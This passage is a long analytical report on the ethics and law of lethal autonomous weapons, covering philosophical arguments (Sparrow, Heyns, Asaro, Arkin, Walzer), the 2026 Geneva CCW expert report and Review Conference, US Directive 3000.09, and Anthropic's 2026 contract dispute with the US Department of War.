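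He considers in turn who might be to blame. The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk, and if the weapon learns from experience, they could neither predict nor control what it did. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer seems easier to blame, because an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But an autonomous weapon picks its own targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice.

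We could hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thinks that punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that moves us as a person's suffering does. A machine with that capacity would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put moral persons at risk.

Sparrow holds that an army cannot fight justly unless someone can be blamed for its killings. He writes that the least we owe an enemy is that someone should accept responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that his relatives are entitled to know who that was and why. Otherwise, he says, we treat the enemy like vermin. Sparrow compares a machine that makes this decision to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to control but is too young to blame. An army could make the commanding officer answer for everything the machine does, but it would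 then sometimes punish officers for things they could not have prevented.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller argue against Sparrow's comparison with children, and I think their example makes it hard to side with him.

The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller hold that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Someone who hands car keys to a learner and walks away is likewise responsible for the crash. According to MacIntosh (2017), who compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle or a police officer on patrol, the law does not treat assigning responsibility as especially difficult either.

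Christof Heyns was less sure in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Commanders answer for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to act, and they may not understand a weapon's programming well enough to meet that test. He listed possible remedies, such as assigning responsibility in advance, or recording every lethal operation and reviewing the footage. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility beforehand. Victims' families would then have someone to hold responsible, but volunteering for blame does not make a person deserve it, so the proposal does not resolve Sparrow's worry about punishing people unfairly.

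Simpson and Müller still leave a smaller responsibility gap. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a specified load and flood, and if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Simpson and Müller think regulators should set a similar tolerance for weapons. If a justified standard allowed one civilian death for every 100 fighters killed, and everyone kept to it, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* kill with nobody answerable. It is hard to call deaths accidental when a regulator approved their rate in advance.

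Sparrow thought that keeping a person in the loop would avoid the problem for a while. He expected armies to remove that person eventually, because battles are getting faster and enemies can jam the radio link. He also saw that a person's approval might not be enough, because a pilot whose display marks an aircraft as hostile relies on the software that marked it. If the software is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

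### Dignity

Heyns also asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war and would save lives on average. If it is, he said, no level of technical competence can justify these weapons. In his view, a human being has to make the decision and take moral responsibility for each life lost. This objection does not depend on finding someone to punish, and it covers enemy fighters as well as civilians. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes that he went further on policing, calling force delivered by unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity".

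Peter Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) reaches the same conclusion through law. A civilian loses protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is intended to help one side against the other. Asaro points out that applying these conditions takes an understanding of tactics, causes and motives, and he agrees with Article 36 that no formula can weigh civilian lives against a military objective. He concludes that commanders have a legal duty to consider the lives at stake, which only a person can fulfil. On this view, a machine that matched the best commander's decisions every time would still not meet the law's requirements.

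Asaro's claim that no known system could weigh contradictory legal perspectives is out of date, since language models now do this routinely. This doesn't affect his main claim, that *no* measure of performance would justify replacing the human. But if the human's duty to consider the decision exists to protect civilians, it loses its purpose once something else protects them better. Asaro therefore has to say that the consideration is valuable in itself. A soldier's parents might well agree that someone should at least have thought about their son before killing him.

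Critics reply that killing people with bullets or bombs is no more respectful than killing them with autonomous weapons. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to a later paper by Sparrow, calls the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. A gunner who shells a map square never learns who was standing in it. Heyns could answer that a person decided to fire the shell. But a person also decides to switch on an autonomous weapon over the same square, and that weapon is at least designed to distinguish between the people there.

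The dignity argument is more persuasive when a weapon classifies individuals, because its algorithms "reduce people to data points", as Human Rights Watch puts it, but a human analyst working from phone records does much the same. Amanda Sharkey (2018) opposes autonomous weapons but concludes that it is wiser not to rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons also compromise dignity. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit.

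*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that dehumanisation also affects the people who use the weapons, and that routine and official authorisation make it worse. Researchers could in principle test this claim, unlike Heyns's, by studying whether officers become more careless about killing when they delegate it.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that most objections to autonomous weapons rest on defects engineers could fix, and that these objections would count equally against driverless cars. They offered two arguments meant to avoid both problems.

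One argument against letting machines make decisions over lives is that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone could write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules, which nobody can do. Its proponents cite the philosopher John McDowell, who held that any such code, however subtle, would eventually produce a result that strikes us as wrong. John Danaher objected in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, that a machine can infer its own principles from large numbers of examples. His objection has become stronger since then, because nobody writes out the rules that a language model follows when it discusses a moral problem. Even if McDowell is right about codes, it doesn't follow that machines can't judge.

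The second argument applies even if the machine's judgment is perfect. A soldier might attack only lawful targets, but do so because he hates their ethnic group. A sociopath might follow the rules and feel nothing about the people he kills. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that recruited such men as a matter of policy, even if they never broke the law. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think this unease is justified, because soldiers in a just war should act for the right reasons. They think an army of machines resembles an army of sociopaths because machines cannot act for reasons at all.

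The argument relies heavily on the comparison with sociopaths. We distrust sociopaths partly because we expect them to do something terrible when nobody is watching, and we have to set that expectation aside in the example. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, replies that real soldiers do not necessarily act ideally either, so machines may be morally preferable. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also judges the argument unsound. Another reply is that the commander could be the one with the right reasons. A guided missile has no intentions, and we ask about those of whoever launched it.

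### The case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, starts his argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* from how soldiers behave. They are frightened, angry and exhausted, and some want revenge for dead friends. A robot has none of these feelings. It also has no life to protect, so where a soldier might shoot an unidentified figure out of fear, a robot can move closer and fire only if the figure fires first. Heyns conceded this point and added that robots do not rape. Arkin does not describe himself as an enthusiast for such weapons, but he calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and thinks engineers have a duty to reduce it.

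His design includes an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders, and blocks it if any of them prohibits it. He uses the conduct of the average human soldier as the standard. His evidence about that conduct comes mainly from a 2006 study of troops in Iraq by the US Army's Surgeon General. Dakota Digital Academy's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* calls the number of war crimes that soldiers in the study admitted or observed "staggering".

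The governor will block an attack on anyone whom the sensors label a civilian, but it will also permit an attack on a farmer whom they mislabel as a fighter. Arkin's comparison also favours the robot by giving it better sensors than the soldier. Asaro notes that a soldier operating a weapon by remote control is out of danger too, and so escapes much of the fear without handing over the decision. Heyns worried about losing the mercy that soldiers sometimes show when no rule demands it, since a machine built to meet the minimum standard would not show it.

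Human judgment also varies outside the military. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of United States asylum decisions by the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. A human being considered every case, yet it is hard to believe that every applicant received what Asaro means by justice. A single program would at least treat identical applications alike, but its errors would affect every courtroom at once. The inconsistency among judges is a good reason to doubt the claim that human deliberation protects people, but not a reason to assume that a particular program would protect them better.

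### Who would accept the 30 strikes

Arkin would use the machine that makes 20 mistakes and try to improve it. Simpson and Müller would first ask who suffers from those mistakes. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would halve everyone's risk, reducing the deaths to about 20. Another would reduce them to about 11 but make a million people five times more likely to die than before. Simpson and Müller reject the second policy because nobody could justify it to that million.

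The same can happen with the strikes. Suppose the officers make 40 of their 50 mistakes in the north of the country and 10 in the south, while the machine would make 4 in the north and 16 in the south. The total falls from 50 to 20, but southerners are in more danger, and Simpson and Müller would have grounds to refuse the machine there. If the risk to civilians fell in both regions, they would allow it, provided its makers had reduced the risk as far as the technology permits.

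Heyns would accept the 30 extra wrongful strikes to keep the decision human. Asaro would too if he had to, but he denies that the choice is so stark, because the machine could advise the officers. If they always follow its advice, the mistakes fall to 20, but Asaro says that a person who merely presses a button to authorise listed targets may be no better than an automaton. If they use their own judgment, they will sometimes be wrong. They might catch 5 of the machine's 20 mistakes but also attack in 15 cases where it rightly advised against it. They would then make 30 mistakes, which is 10 more than the machine alone would make, instead of 30 more. Only experiments can show whether real officers would do better or worse than that.

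Sparrow would ask who is responsible for the machine's 20 wrongful attacks. An army could, at least in principle, try an officer for each of the 50, so his argument seems to imply that 50 wrongful attacks are better than 20 if only the 50 can be blamed on someone. That is uncomfortable, although he could reply that armies which can't prosecute anyone will soon commit more than 20.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that there is always a moral reason against using the machine, but that other reasons can outweigh it, including a large enough reduction in mistakes. In Danaher's version of the problem, a soldier picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine 5 per cent of the time. The gap in the strike example is narrower, 5 per cent against 2, and the three philosophers do not say how large a reduction would be enough.

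Weizenbaum would probably reject the terms of the example. A University of St Andrews lecture on the book repeats his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought a moral objection would not be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. He took this as a warning about people who can argue only over which method works better. The warning is fair, but the army will still use some method even if its critics refuse to compare them.

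### Medical care and money

Asaro intended his principle to apply beyond weapons. He wrote that similar arguments might apply to automated denial of health care, eviction and foreclosure, and Heyns spoke of decisions that subject people to "other grave consequences" besides death. But while an army can usually hold its fire when no officer has time to think, a hospital with one free bed and two dying patients cannot safely wait, because a patient may die while a doctor deliberates.

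Asaro is concerned about people being denied their rights, which suggests a compromise in which software may approve a claim but only a person may refuse one. This could work for a benefit that everyone who qualifies receives, but it cannot work for a hospital bed that two patients need, because giving it to one means refusing the other.

The responsibility gap is less serious outside war, because Sparrow's first premise is a rule of just war and civilian institutions already compensate people for harm that was nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller give the example of mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. They say that if the rate of hallucinations stays within what regulators should accept, the company is not to blame for a particular patient's hallucinations but may still owe compensation. A welfare office could treat errors in its software the same way, though in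 intensive care compensation often comes too late for the patient.

The right-reasons argument hardly applies to money. A pensioner who receives the correct amount on time has little cause to complain that the payment system had no reasons of its own. The argument applies better to nursing or therapy, where patients often want someone to care about them, and Weizenbaum's original worry about ELIZA still seems sound there. But that worry concerns how people receive care, and a hospital could keep human nurses while letting software decide who gets a bed.

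Arkin's comparison with the average human carries over easily, with tiredness in place of fear. It is also easier to check in medicine, because a hospital records which of its patients lived, while after an air strike nobody may ever establish who the dead were. (The hospital still doesn't learn whether a patient it turned away would have survived with treatment.)

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) fits health-care allocation and the distribution of goods better than any of the arguments about war. Walzer holds that what a good means to a society determines how that society should distribute it. Medical care should go to those who need it, public offices to qualified candidates, and ordinary commodities to whoever buys them. He accepts that some people may have much more than others within one sphere, but considers it unjust for them to use that advantage to gain one in another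 sphere, as when a rich patient buys a place at the front of a queue that should be ordered by need.

Walzer's principle doesn't require a person to do the distributing, so software that ranks patients by need satisfies it. A doctor who favours wealthy patients violates it. The danger with software is that it may measure need by a proxy that depends on wealth. If a program estimates medical need from past spending, patients who could afford more treatment in the past look sicker, and money then influences who gets care even though nobody decided that it should.

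Walzer also explains why technical skill does not entitle anyone to set the goal. He answers Plato's comparison of a state to a ship by saying that the navigator may know how to steer, but the passengers decide where to go. Choosing an objective function is like choosing the destination. A parliament has the authority to tell hospitals to save the most years of life, but a programmer who picks the same objective because the data were convenient has no such authority. This supports the form of reservation in which people set the rule and a machine applies it.

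Ronald Dworkin objected in a 1983 review that Walzer relies on shared meanings in exactly the cases where people disagree. When two patients need the same bed, for example, the meaning of medical care does not settle which of them should get it. Walzer can exclude wealth from the decision, but he has to leave the rest to political argument.

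## The 2026 Geneva text on autonomous weapons

The demand for human control over weapons has come closest to becoming international law in Geneva, where states have discussed it since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 convention covers weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate, with separate protocols for particular kinds, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

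In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts to agree on what an instrument about these weapons might contain and to leave its legal form open, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument could be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a political declaration. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a first draft in 2024 and revised it over two and a half years of meetings.

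The group's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is dated 4 September 2026. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), In den Bosch proposed that evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets the last day of a meeting run past midnight, and the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on Saturday the 5th. The report is not binding and mainly lists provisions that a later instrument might contain.

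### The definition in paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the report sets out what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. For example, it determines whether an army's surveillance drone, a computer in a van that analyses the drone's video, and a missile launcher on a hill together count as one. In den Bosch called the paragraph a working characterization, and states can still agree on a different one later.

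The text begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", as Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A drone, a computer and a launcher can therefore count as one system, although two of them could not hurt anyone by themselves. Without this clause, an army could escape the rules by keeping its targeting software in a different vehicle from its missiles.

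The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". In the example, it has to recognise a truck as military, pick that truck and fire at it. According to a United Nations machine transcript of the session on 4 September, in den Bosch put on record that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. Neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria and did not adopt them. An air-defence gun bought to stop rockets would presumably fall within the paragraph if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft by itself. So would a weapon whose operator normally approves each shot but can switch off the approval step.

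The system must also be able to engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life". An earlier version, which Sari (2026) quotes in a working paper on target selection, lacked these words. Some delegations disliked any reference to lethality. According to another United Nations transcript, one argued on 31 August that the term has no legal basis in international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. (That law also protects civilians from injury and their houses from damage.) The compromise was a sub-paragraph about the system's effects. States must read it together with the opening words, in den Bosch said. On his reading, a system that can kill counts whenever an army uses it, which would seem to include an attack that destroys only an empty truck.

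Last, the system must be able to do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The paragraph therefore excludes software that only recommends targets to an officer. Armies have already used such software in several wars. The paragraph sets no minimum for how long the officer must look at the recommendation or how much the officer must know.

A weapon also falls outside the paragraph if people have already chosen a specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch explained that a specific group is one that the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If an officer watches four trucks leave a depot and orders the launcher to destroy those four, the launcher isn't acting autonomously in the report's sense, even if it guides the missiles by itself. If the officer orders it to destroy any military truck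 that uses the road before midnight, the launcher is acting autonomously, because the officer has chosen only a category and the system determines which trucks belong to it.

### Sari's criticism

Sari thinks the definition's scope is unclear, starting with the phrase "operating together". In June 2026 the draft still used "functionally integrated", which made a component part of the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the system under the earlier wording. But the station and the battery do operate together, at least in the ordinary sense of the words.

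In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this, because armies increasingly connect many sensors and weapons in a network. One drone may spot a truck, a second may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. Ten minutes later, different machines may do each job. The combination of machines that counts as an autonomous weapon system therefore changes, and people may not be able to predict it.

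The word "capable" widens the scope again. Taken literally, it could make a sensor count as a component because the sensor might contribute to an autonomous attack, even if it never does. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states to check that each new weapon is lawful before they use it. (The British campaign group took its name from this article.) Sari points out that if a weather station is part of a weapon, a state may have to review the weather station too. He cannot tell whether the drafters intended that.

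He accepts that a wide definition isn't necessarily a flaw. Under the narrower one, an army could have argued that it had no autonomous weapon system because no single sensor in its network of hundreds was necessary to any launcher. But a wide definition is useful only if people can apply it, and it is difficult to say who "a human being operating the system" is in a network where dozens of people may each operate one part. It is unclear, for example, whether an analyst at a distant base who adjusts a camera has intervened in the attack.

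### Control, prohibitions and restrictions

The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's draft as of 18 December that year, would allow states to use autonomous weapons only in line with the law of war. States would have to distinguish fighters from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain and take precautions. The draft would prohibit using the weapons to attack civilians. It would also bar states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any system that cannot be used in compliance with the law. They could keep a minimum quantity of such systems for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

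Most of this is already law, since no army may attack civilians with any weapon. The rule on making and stockpiling goes further because it would apply before anyone fires, but it would ban very few weapons. Even a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians can be used lawfully against warships on the open sea or in an uninhabited desert. A state could therefore keep it, and whether its use was lawful would depend on where commanders sent it.

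The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the September report keeps a similar requirement. When in den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, he described control and human judgment as a way to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript. He also listed measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, provisions on responsibility, and a requirement that people be able to understand how the weapon's use and effects will vary with circumstances.

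States already disagree about what the control requirement means. Before the report's adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, paragraph 36(d) still allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. The group Article 36 had rejected exactly this arrangement in 2013. Both sides could claim that the Geneva wording supports them, which may be why both could accept it.

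### What the final day removed

American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the report on its last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and civil society observers had left at the organisers' request. The Washington Post based this account, relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. Austria confirmed part of the account at the preparatory meeting, complaining of "important paragraphs deleted" and of late changes by "a few delegations", which it didn't name.

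The two delegations removed the requirement that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". The text still requires that people can understand the weapon's anticipated effects, but this is weaker, because a weapon could meet it even if the commander knows that it hits the wrong vehicle one time in ten.

They also deleted a provision that people must review military targets identified by AI before an attack. This was arguably the largest loss, because the provision would have covered systems outside the definition in paragraph 25. A system that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under the report, but the provision would have required someone to check those targets.

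The final version also dropped a provision on taking ethical considerations into account. Human Rights Watch reported further cuts, according to IANS. The text does not refer to explainability or traceability, which would narrow the responsibility gap by helping investigators work out how a system reached a decision and who should answer for it. It no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons. The draft had referred to international law generally, but the final version's legal framework is international humanitarian law alone. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so the narrower wording gives no guidance on police forces or border guards that buy the same weapons.

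Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The organisation had good reason to, because rejecting the report would have left the treaty's supporters with no agreed text two months before the conference that was to decide the next steps.

### The Review Conference, 16–21 November

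Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the draft. A year later Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counted more than 70. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of the CCW's 128 parties, according to a Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026). The campaign's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) reports that more than 120 states favour a binding treaty of some kind, though that is a weaker commitment than agreeing to negotiate from a particular draft. These are a campaign's figures, but they are based on governments' public statements.

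At the CCW a majority has no power to decide. The fullest account of the week comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who writes as an open supporter of a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. Once the conference got going, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. The wording then changed as follows:

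| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
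| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. At two in the morning Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and an hour and a half later neither was in the text.

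The change of verb may matter less than the other changes, though it got most of the attention. In 2019, at Russia's proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty, so a mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to one. The more serious losses are the word "protocol" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have settled that the result is binding and that it forbids something. Because the work must again proceed by consensus, the United States or Russia can stop it at any point.

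Løvold concludes that states which want real rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The obvious place is the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before, and that only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined it in opposition. The American delegation warned against the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of the technology.

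When the CCW's parties could not agree to ban anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, a group of states negotiated a ban outside the convention and signed the treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could be much stricter than anything the CCW's parties will agree to by consensus, but it would not bind the armies with the most advanced weapons. Supporters hope it would still make the weapons disreputable, as the landmine treaty did to some extent.

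### Three positions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in upholding the law of war, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also asked states to add a ban on systems designed or used to target people directly. It wants restrictions on the remaining systems, including a rule that they attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers, which are military however they are used. A school becomes a lawful target if soldiers turn it into a barracks, but a person would have to judge whether they had done so and were still there.

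A practical reason for treating people differently from tanks is that a person's legal status can change. A soldier who is wounded or tries to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and the signs may be slight. But tanks have crews, so the ICRC's rule would protect a soldier on foot from an autonomous weapon and leave the four soldiers inside a tank exposed to one. That difference is hard to defend if the objection is that a machine should never decide to kill a person, but easier to defend if the worry is about mistakes.

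The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asks for almost the same prohibitions, on systems that people can't properly control and on systems that target people. It also demands "meaningful human control over all weapons systems", which covers weapons outside paragraph 25, including one that fires only after an officer has approved a target from a computer's list. If the officer has no time to examine each target, the approval still counts as human intervention under the Geneva definition, but it doesn't meet the campaign's standard of meaningful human control.

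The United States prefers guidelines to a treaty because, it argues, international humanitarian law already governs how armies fight. Russia, India and Turkey support that position (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The argument is stronger than its critics tend to admit. The duty to spare civilians has never depended on the type of weapon, and a definition written in 2026 may fit the weapons of 2036 badly, as Sari's networks already suggest. Its weakness is that states agree on the general rules but not on what those rules require of a commander who lets a machine choose targets for six hours. Austria warned in September that each country will decide this for itself if states don't agree on an answer.

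Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It added that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could significantly reduce harm. The United States had argued more fully, in a 2018 working paper for the expert group, that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise and so reduce civilian casualties. This is close to the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument, and it could be true. But precision doesn't help if the system has picked the wrong target. Governments that expect these weapons to outperform soldiers should also find it easy to promise that they will be reliable, yet the two delegations struck out the word "reliable". A lawyer for either government might reply that no munition is perfectly reliable, and that a vague standard invites accusations after every accident.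 That would be a better reason to ask for a precise threshold than to have none.

None of these positions would exclude AI from war. The Red Cross and the campaign would both let an automatic system shoot down an incoming rocket, and neither asks armies to stop using AI for translation, supply or maintenance. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a computer vision system that draws an operator's attention to objects in view but cannot act on them. That system would remain lawful under every proposal, but a complete exclusion of AI would ban it, along with much of the equipment that already helps crews tell an airliner from a bomber. The American and Russian position is furthest from exclusion, since it adds no binding limits beyond those that already apply to a rifle.

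### Compared with what the Vatican asks

The Holy See wants a moratorium followed by a binding treaty, while the Geneva talks have produced a non-binding report and a mandate that may never lead to a treaty. The Holy See would also prohibit systems that select people as targets. The draft that states took into the final week had no such prohibition, which is why the ICRC was still asking for one. The Holy See wants control to be "effective, self-aware and responsible", while the report calls for control that ensures compliance with the law.

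That last difference concerns why a human is needed at all. If people must control a weapon so that it obeys the law, then a machine that obeyed the law better than any soldier would weaken the case for control. It would not affect the Vatican's argument from conscience, which Leo XIV extended in *Magnifica Humanitas* to every irreversible decision. The provision on ethical considerations was the part of the draft that could have given such an argument some legal weight. The deleted review of AI-identified targets would also have addressed Leo's worry about people who become data on a list long before anyone fires.

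The Holy See's own proposal is also narrower than Pope Francis's principle that no machine should choose to take a life. Like the ICRC's rule, it would still let a machine select a tank with people inside as a target.

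## The United States directive on weapons and the Anthropic contract dispute

The United States resisted new rules in Geneva, but its armed forces have had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In early 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, got into a dispute with Anthropic, an AI supplier, over whether a private contract could set a stricter limit than the policy does.

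### What the directive requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. The vagueness is deliberate: in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government said "appropriate" was a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase has been central to the American position at the UN and that the revision did not change it.

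The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Suppose a commander sends out a drone to destroy any enemy tank of a certain model that enters one valley in the next six hours. Under the directive, this drone is an autonomous weapon system because it selects its targets without further intervention by an operator. As in the Geneva report, it would not count as one if an officer had picked out a particular formation of tanks. The commander exercises judgment by choosing the weapon, the valley and the hours. If the drone can't complete the attack within those limits, it must break off or request more input from an operator.

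Three senior officials must approve the drone before it enters formal development: the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Fielding the drone requires a second approval, in which the undersecretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. By then testers must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including an enemy trying to defeat it. A substantial change to its algorithms, its targets or where it will operate requires repeating both reviews.

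Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects are exempt from the senior review, as are non-lethal systems that act only on equipment, such as jammers, and all semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous even if its software finds, tracks and prioritises targets, provided the operator makes the final selection. The directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon system. A weapon whose operator picks from a computer's list of people may therefore need neither of the two rounds of approval required for an autonomous weapon that attacks people. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

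The directive is more specific about testing than anything states have agreed in Geneva. Its ethical principles require AI to be "reliable", a word that American diplomats helped to strike from the Geneva report. But the directive asks the department only to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and the department decides what is acceptable. It is also internal policy, so the department can rewrite it. As Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026) points out, no American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons.

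### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed evidence. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The company could not enforce these limits itself, because it could neither see how the department used Claude nor stop it.

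In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

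Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called partially autonomous weapons vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he objected that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons and that proper guardrails do not exist yet. He had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

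This objection no longer applies once the models are good enough. His objection to mass surveillance, however, gets stronger as the technology improves. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life, and better models would make that easier.

The statement did not specify how reliable a model would have to be before Anthropic lifted the limit on weapons. The directive's reviews could have served as a test. If Amodei was right about the models, a weapon built on them should have failed those reviews, and Anthropic's restriction would have made little difference to the department for the time being. The department could then fairly ask why the company needed the restriction. The best answer is probably that officials can waive or rewrite their own directive but can't change a contract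 without the other party's consent.

### Who should decide

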